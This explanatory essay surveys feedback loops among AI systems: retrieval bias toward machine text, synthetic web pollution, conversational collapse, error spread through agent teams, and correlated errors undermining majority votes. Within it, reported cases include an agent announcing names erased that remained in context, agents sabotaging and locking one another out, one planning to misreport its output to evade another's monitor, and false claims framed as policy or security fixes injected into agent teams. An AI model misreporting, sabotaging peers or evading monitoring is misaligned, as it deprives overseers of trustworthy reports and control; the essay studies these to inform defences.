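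Druck and Smith suggest that the model is biased towards its own work, but their test cannot separate the effect of a page's style from that of its content. A self-authored page contains the model's earlier answer to the same question, based on nearly the same sources. When the model answers again, it will tend to reach a similar conclusion, and its earlier article is the page that best supports that conclusion. A human-written article with the same answer might be cited just as often. Druck and Smith did not test that, nor whether one model favours articles by another.

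An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of style. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 rewrite human passages while keeping the facts the same. Both models preferred the machine-written versions when rating general quality. When they rated how suitable each passage was for answering a question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference, although LLaMA 2 did. When the models answered questions from pairs of passages, they showed no overall preference for their own text. The models are old and the task is different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the effect in *RAG Collapse* comes more from content than from style. If so, rewording an AI answer before publishing it would do little to weaken the loop.

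### Do search systems favour machine-written text?

A search system has to find a page before a model can cite it. Many search systems use a retriever, a model that converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well they match the question. Several earlier studies reported that retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, an effect called source bias.

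Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the bias toward machine-written text in four retrievers but traced it to their training. All four were trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. Retrievers without such training had no consistent preference. One of them, Contriever, was initially better at ranking the right passage first when a human had written it. On a set of scientific claims, it scored 27.7 for human passages and 22.7 for machine versions. After training on MS MARCO, it scored 24.0 for human passages and 31.0 for machine versions.

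A broader test gave much the same result. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five that had learned mainly from relevance judgments favoured machine-written text in nearly every case, while the other eight gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues attribute this preference to the passages people mark as relevant, which tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the rest. A retriever can learn to reward those features, which machine-written text also has.

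The two papers differ on how much fluency matters. Xion and Nejdl measured how predictable each passage was to the retriever and found that this was almost unrelated to relevance. Huang and colleagues found that more predictable passages scored higher, but the correlations were only about 0.02 to 0.03 in size. Predictability therefore explains at most a small part of the bias. Both papers tested open research models, so their results don't show how strong the bias is in commercial search engines.

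Machine-written pages can also rank highly because someone designed them to. For each of 1,000 questions, *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) started with ten web pages and added 20 synthetic articles, one at a time. A small model wrote the articles by combining the original pages, following instructions to act as a search-ranking specialist and include distinctive keywords. When synthetic articles made up half of the pool, they filled 68% of the top ten places under a standard keyword-matching formula and 76% when a language model did the ranking. At two-thirds of the pool, they filled about 80% under both. The keyword formula involves no learned preferences, so its results reflect how well the articles matched the questions.

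Accuracy barely changed. The share of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 67.7% with the keyword formula and rose from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model. The judging model found the correct answer in 67% of the synthetic articles but only 52% of the original pages, which helps explain why accuracy didn't drop further. Monitoring accuracy alone would miss that the answers by then drew mostly on rewritten copies of the same few pages.

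An earlier simulation found that search results can get worse while the average accuracy of models' answers holds steady. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) fed the answers of five language models back into a search collection for ten rounds. At first, the additions made correct answers easier to find. On one set of trivia questions, a keyword search returned a correct answer among its top five results for 82.0% of questions, up from 62.5%. But between the first round and the last, the same measure fell by an average of 21.4% on one set of questions and 19.4% on another, while the accuracy of the models' own answers stayed about level. One likely reason is that the models kept answering the same questions correctly, while their mistakes pushed correct pages out of the results for questions they were already getting wrong, which didn't change their accuracy score.

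### Different models that share one store

Self-preference and ranking speed up the loop, but answers can converge without either. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) put 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies into a shared store and asked three small models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, for one sentence on the future of Bitcoin. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the store, wrote 40 answers and added one of them to the store. Because the selection was random, no search system could favour machine-written posts.

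The models began with different answers. Meta's model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, DeepSeek's mentioned large companies adopting cryptocurrency, and Mistral's mentioned regulation and new digital currencies. By the last step, all three gave almost the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutional integration, a growing user base and regulatory decisions. A measure of the distance between their average answers fell from over 20 to about 5, and each model's 40 answers also became nearly identical.

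Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee varied answers if they all read from the same store. The experiment is small, though, with one question and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models also added three posts at every step while people added none, so synthetic posts outnumbered human ones after seven steps and made up 90% of the store by the end. A mathematical version, which replaces the language models with simple mixtures of bell curves, converges completely, but it also assumes that people add nothing new.

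### What would new human writing change?

*RAG Collapse* makes the same assumption, since no new human content entered its simulated web either. By Graphite's count, people still write roughly half of new articles, and the world they write about keeps changing. A real list of the best streamers, for example, would have to change when somebody new became popular. Druck and Smith say their simulations do not prove that collapse is already happening online, and the rates they report should not be read as forecasts.

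A small but steady supply of real data can protect models in training, but this protection does not carry over directly to retrieval, because a new human-written page helps only if it ranks among the few pages the model reads. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, human-written pages made up half of the pool but only a quarter to a third of the top ten. The synthetic articles were built to rank well, so the disadvantage may be smaller elsewhere.

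A human page may strongly influence the model's answers once the model reads it. Druck and Smith counted how many of ten source pages mentioned each item and how many of ten answers did. Items generally appeared in more answers than pages. A single new page could therefore bring a forgotten streamer back into the answers, provided that pages the model wrote don't draw its attention away from the new one. A direct test would repeat the Search version with new human pages in every round and vary their number until the answers stopped collapsing.

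Agents may also be blocked from reading some of the best human writing. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite evidence that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Bandara and colleagues report that Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers in July 2025 unless a site's owner allows them. Publishers have good commercial reasons to block crawlers, but doing so can leave agents with a larger share of synthetic pages than human readers find.

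Human writing doesn't always bring in new information either. Druck and Smith give the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films, then writes the article without its help. An AI-text detector would correctly class the article as human-written, even though the selection of films came from ChatGPT. A reviewer who had watched the films and chosen independently would give the next agent information that the loop did not already contain.

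## What happens when agents talk to one another or share a memory?

Agents can also pass text to one another directly, through messages and stored notes. The language model inside an agent keeps nothing between calls, so each time the agent acts, the program around the model assembles a block of text, called the context, for the model to continue. The context may contain the user's instructions, results from tools, recent messages and notes from earlier sessions. Another agent's message therefore reaches the model as text, like everything else in the context, and so does any label showing who sent it.

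*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes this process in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. At every turn, OpenClaw adds files to the context that describe the agent's personality, its instructions and its user. The agent also keeps long-term notes and daily logs, which it can search. Before compressing a context that has grown too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important. The agent can edit all of these files, so a claim from another agent's message can end up among its own standing instructions.

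Labeling messages with their sender doesn't always prevent confusion about who wrote them. One of the agents in the study, Flux, saw its own chat messages tagged with its user ID and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It posted its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy, and the confusion lasted about six minutes. Deleting a note doesn't always remove the information in it either. When a researcher demanded that an agent called Ash erase some names, Ash removed them from its memory files and announced that the record was gone, but the names were still in the context of the current conversation.

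### How a guess becomes a fact

A claim can lose its caveats as agents summarise, store and recall it. In this invented example, three agents help run an online shop where some orders have failed.

| Step | What happens | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads the log of one server and messages agent B | "The payment provider's update may have caused the failed orders. I have checked one server out of three." |
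| 2 | B summarises the day's messages | "Failed orders probably due to the payment provider's update." |
| 3 | B shortens the summary and stores it in a shared memory | "Cause of failed orders: payment provider's update." |
| 4 | A month later, agent C searches the memory and advises the owner | "This provider has caused failed orders before. Consider replacing it." |

Each rewriting keeps the conclusion and drops words that seem unnecessary. If each of the three rewritings had an 80% chance of keeping the qualification, all three would keep it only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). C can't restore a lost qualification from the stored note, because the note doesn't mention how many servers A checked. If A searches the memory later, it will find its own guess recorded as the established cause.

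### Conversations that stay close to their start

Retelling distorts single claims, and a long conversation can also narrow the range of things agents talk about. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no topic or task. Each copy received recent messages and passages from a memory of earlier ones, but nothing from outside the conversation. They ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

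Kong and colleagues divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and turned each block into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, much as a retriever does. They then measured how far each block had moved from the first one:

distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two lists)

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The agents' vocabulary grew throughout, but the meaning of what they wrote drifted from its starting point early on, and the distance then levelled off. The mean distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.192. Kong and colleagues compared agents' conversations with Reddit threads of the same length on the same topics. The human discussions scored 0.140 higher on this distance measure and covered a more varied set of meanings. But people on Reddit can bring in news and experience, so the gap reflects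 the agents' isolation as well as any difference between models and people.

"Collapse" is a strong word for this result. The conversations mostly stopped changing, but a separate score for the variety of meanings within them fell by only 0.020. A classifier could also still identify which model had written the later text, so the models had not all become alike. The experiment did not measure whether the agents' statements were true.

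Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to restore variety, including removing the memory, mixing models from different companies and making the models less likely to agree, but none worked reliably. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to produce more varied output made separate conversations differ more, but only because each degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

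These 13 failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Most tests used three runs of 200 rounds per model, which could easily miss a modest improvement, and each method had only one or a few versions. One method injected random noise every 30 rounds, but none gave agents a real task or new facts, which would be a very different intervention.

A single model that kept reading its own output showed a similar pattern, changing early on and then more slowly, so conversation between agents may not be the cause. The narrowing was easier to see than in a group because the single model's vocabulary also stayed small. Kong and colleagues suspect that models increasingly repeat patterns already in their context. In the small model Llama 3 8B, they found components that look up an earlier passage and make whatever followed it a more likely prediction. That continuation was the model's top prediction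 in 61.1% of the 759 cases they examined.

### How one error spreads through a team

A false claim can spread even when the conversation around it stays varied. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (*From Spark to Fire*, 2026) tracked one such claim through teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. They put an outdated but plausible notice about a data source in the first agent's standing instructions, then counted the agents that repeated or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

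How the claim spread depended on how the agents were connected. In a chain, it moved forward one agent at a time. In a star, where workers communicate through a central agent, it reached all the workers soon after the central agent adopted it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly every agent within three message steps. The claim eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including some with a designated reviewer.

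In both star frameworks, a claim that started with the central agent spread to the whole team, but one that started with a worker reached 15.9% of the team in one framework and 9.7% in the other.

Xie and colleagues model the spread much as an epidemiologist would model an infection. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the claim, β the chance that one agent passes it to another in a round, and δ the chance that an agent drops it:

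sᵢ next = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × sⱼ)]

The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them passes on the claim. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads three others that all hold the claim has a 75% chance of adopting it in the next round (1 − 0.63³).

A rare claim should spread at first if β × ρ > δ, where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network's connections can amplify a signal. When n agents all read one another, ρ is n − 1. The values fitted to the mesh were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With five agents, a claim that starts with one of them would reach about 2.5 agents on average after one round (1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 4). This growth factor plays the same role as g in the simple model of accumulation.

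The condition is less useful for chains. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the formula predicts no growth even though the claim can still reach the last agent. Xie and colleagues present the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not as a calibrated predictor of risk.

### Why apparent authority matters

The planted notice had an advantage over most errors because agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions. In a second set of tests, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as messages instead. Plainly worded claims rarely reached the team's final output, except in one combination of framework and task, where they did in 46.7% of runs. When the same kind of claim was framed as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final output in 76.7% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 31.7% to 51.7% of runs in the sixth, CrewAI.

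Teams can therefore reject many errors that look like ordinary claims. These results are weak evidence of how often an agent's honest mistake becomes a consensus, because agents don't usually present such mistakes as policy. But a shared memory could give a mistake some of the authority of a policy if agents treat the memory's contents as settled.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time because later work builds on them. They cite the finding that teams accumulated 1.0 contaminated rounds before a correction at step 2 and 3.9 before one at step 6. These figures measure how much material needs correcting, but not whether the later correction was less likely to work.

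### A defence that traces claims

To stop the spread, Xie and colleagues put a program between the agents. It splits every message into claims and compares them with a lineage graph, which records earlier claims, where they came from, and how they support or contradict one another. The program lets through claims that follow from confirmed ones and sends back claims that contradict confirmed ones, with the evidence attached. Depending on its setting, it either labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base. Claims labeled uncertain can still reach other agents, but they don't count as confirmed no matter how often agents repeat them.

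The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of inserted message. "Speed" skips outside checks on uncertain claims, "Balanced" checks those from influential agents, and "Strict" checks all of them.

| Method | False claim kept out of final output | Usable output without the claim | Tokens per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
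| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Some results were weaker than the averages. With the Speed setting, one framework kept out only 58.3% of claims framed as company policy. The Strict setting used about 4.5 times as many tokens as self-review and took 218 seconds per usable output instead of 92.

Blocking bad claims was essential to the defence. When Xie and colleagues left the checks on but no longer stopped or returned bad claims, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% without any defence. The record also depends on the quality of the checks, because if the program wrongly confirms a claim, later copies of it will pass as confirmed. The checks relied on a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues built, and a company might not have an equivalent for its own work.

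### What happened in agent societies?

Much larger groups of agents also exchange messages without a shared project. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that a society of agents cannot remain safe if it keeps learning from itself in complete isolation. Safety here means both factual accuracy and adherence to human norms. The paper supports the claim with an experiment, a mathematical argument and threads from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

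In the experiment, Wang and colleagues ran two closed systems for 20 rounds, both built on the small model Qwen3-8B. In one, an agent wrote questions, another answered them, and both learned from the results. In the other, agents discussed topics and summarised what they had learned in a memory. Both systems became easier to trick into giving harmful answers and less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions. Accuracy fell faster in the system with the memory, and the researchers suggest that summarising may have reinforced errors. That would fit the example of the online shop, but they did not trace any error through the memory. They also didn't run a comparison system that received outside information, so they can't show that isolation caused the decline.

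The mathematical argument relies on a standard result in information theory. If nothing new about human norms enters a system, the information it holds about them cannot increase:

information next round ≤ information now

This rules out a gain but doesn't force a loss, since a system that retained everything would also satisfy it. To derive a loss, Wang and colleagues assume that a safe behaviour becomes less likely when neither it nor anything similar appears in a round's training data. Rare cases disappear in much the same way during model collapse. They formally conclude that isolated systems typically degrade, which is weaker than a claim of impossibility.

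Moltbook is poor evidence for either version. Wang and colleagues present selected threads without counting how often agents disagreed or corrected one another. In one thread, an agent announced a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote doctrine for it. Wang and colleagues call this a consensus hallucination, but playing along with a joke isn't the same as adopting a false belief. In another, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key. Some agents joined in the joke, but they also recommended replacing the key, which is good advice.

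Moltbook was not isolated from human influence either. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Agents on the forum normally ran on a fixed schedule, so he used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8% posted irregularly, which he takes as a sign of human prompting. None of the six themes that attracted public attention began with a clearly autonomous account, and the first Crustafarian post came from an account that posted irregularly. Li also identifies four accounts that wrote about a third of all comments as a bot farm. One of them, WinWard, was behind a call for AI autonomy that Wang and colleagues treat as a typical case of agents flattering one another.

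Timing is indirect evidence of autonomy, and an account that posts irregularly may still have written a particular post by itself. Li's main check uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which irregular accounts returned first. He explains that autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to log them in again, but elsewhere he says that regular accounts surged after the restart because they didn't need that help. His case against treating Moltbook as a closed society is stronger than his estimate of how many agents were autonomous.

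The forum also had little of the back-and-forth that a conversational loop requires. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other did the same in return only about 1% of the time. Agents can still influence one another without talking. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents on the forum shifted their content towards what received upvotes.

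### When do agents correct one another?

Developers often have agents debate or review one another's work to remove errors. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Du and others for using debate to improve models' factual accuracy and reasoning. Kong and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of models outperformed single models at solving problems and generating ideas. Barrak's reviewing agents corrected more answers than they spoiled.

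Review can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the first agent is right. Suppose a reviewer repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. If 60% of the first answers are right, review raises accuracy to 69%. If 90% are right, it lowers accuracy to 88.5%, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. At these rates, review stops helping once the first agent is right about 86% of the time. Reviewers that make the same mistakes as the first agent will repair fewer of them.

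A reviewer is much better placed to catch an error when it can test the claim. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Doug explained to another, Mira, how to download research papers. The instructions had worked on Doug's machine, but when Mira tried them, it got a suspiciously small file that turned out to be a page that blocks automated visitors. Mira reported this, Doug suggested another address, and that one worked. If Mira had stored the original instructions without trying them, they could have misled any agent that read them later.

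Agents can also catch errors by comparing reports that overlap. Anthropic had a listening agent choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that any might be unreliable. The scouts' areas overlapped, so lies eventually contradicted honest reports. As that rate increased, Anthropic's Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while its Sonnet models fell to 62%. The honest scouts based their reports on the simulated world, not on one another's reports. Four agents that had all read the same stored note could not have exposed an error in it by comparing their reports.

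An agent that notices an error also has to point it out. Ash correctly worked out that Flux was reading its own messages but did not intervene. The groups that failed Anthropic's test with privately held facts may have had a similar weakness.

Agents that can talk to one another don't always learn from one another's failures. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those working on similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned one another. In another experiment, agents with no way to coordinate flooded a shared job queue with 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on rules could prevent such failures, if the agents are inclined to cooperate.

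Conflicting instructions can lead agents to mislead one another on purpose. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing it. One agent planned to make its version report the wrong language so that another agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

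Some groups recovered. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, although they sometimes locked one another out first. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents explained their conflicting instructions to one another in notes, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide.

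## Why is agreement among agents weak evidence?

Agents may agree on a wrong answer because some copied others, which is a form of contamination and can create a feedback loop. They may also make the same mistakes without any contact because they share a model, training data or a source. Either can make a majority vote pick the wrong answer. For example, an answer given by three of five agents wins even if two of them copied the third or all three misread the same document.

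*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two sets of three analysts who all predict that a company will default. In the first, one analyst has studied the company's accounts, another has its payment data and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second, all three wrote different, detailed arguments from the same credit-rating report. The vote is the same in both sets, but the second gives much less reason to expect a default. Bara proves that a method that uses only the reports cannot, in general, distinguish such cases. Independent evidence can produce nearly identical reports, and a single source can produce very different ones. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) therefore defines independence by origin, so two claims corroborate each other only if they share no original source.

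Bara also had a language model write reports on invented documents and combined the reports as if they were independent. With one report, the estimated range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, that fell to 26.3%, because the range had narrowed without any new evidence. Spreading a fixed number of reports over 16 documents removed the overconfidence. A program that grouped similar reports as duplicates helped little, because its results depended strongly on how the reports were presented and hardly at all on how many sources they had.

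Treating every agreement as copying would also be a mistake. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that an agent discards evidence when it mistakes a new observation for a copy.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose n equally accurate sources each have error variance v, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of their average:

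variance of the average = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With m independent sources, it would be v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0, the effective number of sources is n, and if ρ is 1, the effective number is 1. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4, independent sources. Adding more would barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here.

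Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, also report a figure of 1.4, for ten AI forecasters in a simulated prediction market. The forecasters were copies of Llama 3.1 8B that bet on which of two answers to a TruthfulQA question was correct. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.696 between the agents' records of right and wrong answers. They put this into the same formula, which gives 1.38, so their figure illustrates the formula but doesn't confirm it. The market's accuracy, which is separate evidence, stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40, while a single agent scored 70.2%.

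Most of the agreement among agents in this market could have arisen without contact between them. The agents could see the current price, so they might have followed one another, but when copies of a model answered separately, the correlation was still 0.679 on average across four model families, and 0.588 for Llama.

The effective number measures the noise in an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit on that accuracy by assuming that each source's answer depends on a random score that is partly shared with the other sources. If every source is right 70% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.4, adding more sources cannot bring the vote's error rate below about 20%.

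Voting can still work well when the wrong answers differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes this point about repeated answers from one model. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right and a 10% chance of being each of six wrong options, the right option will win a large vote. If one wrong option has a 50% chance instead, adding votes makes that option more likely to win.

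### How an information cascade starts

In an information cascade, agents answer one after another, and later agents ignore their own evidence because the earlier answers outweigh it. Economists set out the theory in 1992, in Banerjee's *A simple model of herd behavior* and in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A theory of fads, fashion, custom, and cultural change as informational cascades*.

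Suppose agents decide one after another whether a document is genuine or forged, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each agent has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Each agent also sees the earlier agents' answers but not their clues, and follows its own clue if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first agent's clue points to a forgery, so it answers "forged". If the second agent's clue agrees, it gives the same answer. If its clue disagrees, the evidence is balanced and it answers "genuine". Either way, its answer reveals its clue. Now suppose that both have answered "forged" and the third agent's clue points to "genuine". By Bayes' rule, the third agent multiplies the odds from each clue:

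odds of a forgery = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 7 / 3

The probability of a forgery is still 70%, so the third agent answers "forged" despite its own clue. The fourth agent can work out that the third would have given this answer whatever its clue was, so it learns nothing from that answer. It faces the same choice as the third agent did, and so does every later agent.

The first two clues are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases they cancel out, and the next two agents start over. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A hundred identical answers in such a cascade provide no more evidence than the two matching clues that started it. If 101 agents had shared their clues instead, the majority of the clues would have been right more than 99.99% of the time.

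Two unlucky clues are enough to cause this error, whereas Xie and colleagues planted false claims in teams of agents. The error is also easy to correct. Two matching clues give odds of about 5.4 to 1, while inspecting the document with a method that is 95% reliable gives odds of 19 to 1. An agent that makes this check should therefore trust its own result over the clues, and later agents should too if they know it made the check.

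Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, extend the theory to agents that use language models. In their design, a language model turns a text into a simple observation, and a separate program uses Bayes' rule to update the agent's belief. They prove that a sequence of such agents will form a cascade, even if the agents share a limited number of private observations. Ordinary agents have no separate program for Bayes' rule and may give earlier answers too much or too little weight, so the proof doesn't show how often they form cascades.

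Social influence does not always produce a cascade. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) explains that a cascade requires each choice to feed back into a signal that later agents see, such as a popularity count. Even then, the group may recover if its members give enough weight to their own judgement. In an experiment where people could see which songs were popular, the rankings came to match the songs' appeal more closely as people made more choices.

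### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture.

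Later studies measured the correlation used in the formula. Two tested models as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation in forecasts, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measured it in decisions about how prediction markets should pay out. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to each correlation.

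| Models | Source | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from 7 families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 5 small open-weight judges | Hossain and colleagues | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 3 forecasting models | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek settling markets | *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* | 0.60 | 1.4 |

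*The Oracle's Fingerprint* itself puts its effective number at about 1.3, slightly more than the formula gives.

Agreement still carries some information. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while a single judge was right on about 68% of all questions. But nine equally accurate, independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong, and these nine were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of all questions, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli found that the questions' difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained little of the shortfall.

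Hossain and colleagues' results support Kim and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar errors. The three frontier judges were right about 92% of the time and the small ones 66%, yet the frontier judges' errors were much more strongly correlated. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. In markets, correlated errors could lead many agents to trade the same way at once, a risk that Wang and Saxena (2026) examine in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*.

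Wrong labels in the answer key could explain part of this pattern. Accurate judges make few errors of their own, so a larger share of their apparent errors are cases where they are right and the label is wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and judges with a measured accuracy of 92% otherwise erred independently, their apparent errors would still have a correlation of about 0.43. On a second dataset, about safety, the same three judges matched the labels only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60. Wrong labels alone could produce that correlation only if they made up about a quarter of the dataset, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

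The cause is less clear. Begin and colleagues blame preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the kinds of answers that people or another model preferred. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Hossain and colleagues briefly trained three small models with a related method, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The two results are compatible, because preference training may make copies of one model more predictable without making different models more alike.

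### When does mixing models help?

Mixing models reduces shared errors. In Begin and colleagues' separate runs, the correlation was 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies of one model. By the formula, ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, also lowered the correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44, without a clear change in accuracy.

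For forecasts that agents average, a standard identity shows how much disagreement helps:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose two agents give an event probabilities of 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Their average forecast, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference of 0.0225 comes from their disagreement. But the second agent's forecast alone is much more accurate than the average forecast. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) therefore tests whether a vote beats its best member, which is harder than beating its average member.

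In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined AI forecasts on 113 questions, using a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts were very similar, gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding a less similar model, which they had fine-tuned for forecasting, gained about 2.7. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but the best combination of five forecasts scored about 1.7 points lower without it. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact gains.

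A vote among different models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

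A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a better vote either. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small judges to six frontier judges, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges in the table reached 93.3% alone. On the safety dataset, though, the same mixture had the most accurate vote of any group, at 71.3%. An average correlation can also hide a small group of judges that fail together. In one test, they changed the answer key so that such a group was wrong more often. The effective number implied by the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even as the majority became less reliable.

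Shared sources can cancel the benefit of using different models, as happened when Wang, Pang and colleagues' three models read from one store. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that when all agents have the same fixed evidence, another agent can add judgement, which may expose a weak argument, but can't add missing information. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed often accepted a rumour, and neither a majority vote nor a judge with access to the original material solved the problem.

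Conversely, copies of one model can help one another if they have different evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini 375 questions from a prediction market, with up to 30 documents per question. Each agent received the most relevant half of the documents and a different share of the rest. The agents made forecasts, read one another's reasons and forecast again. Their accuracy was 77.9%, 4 to 8 percentage points higher than that of the best competing methods, which used the same documents. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when every agent received identical evidence.

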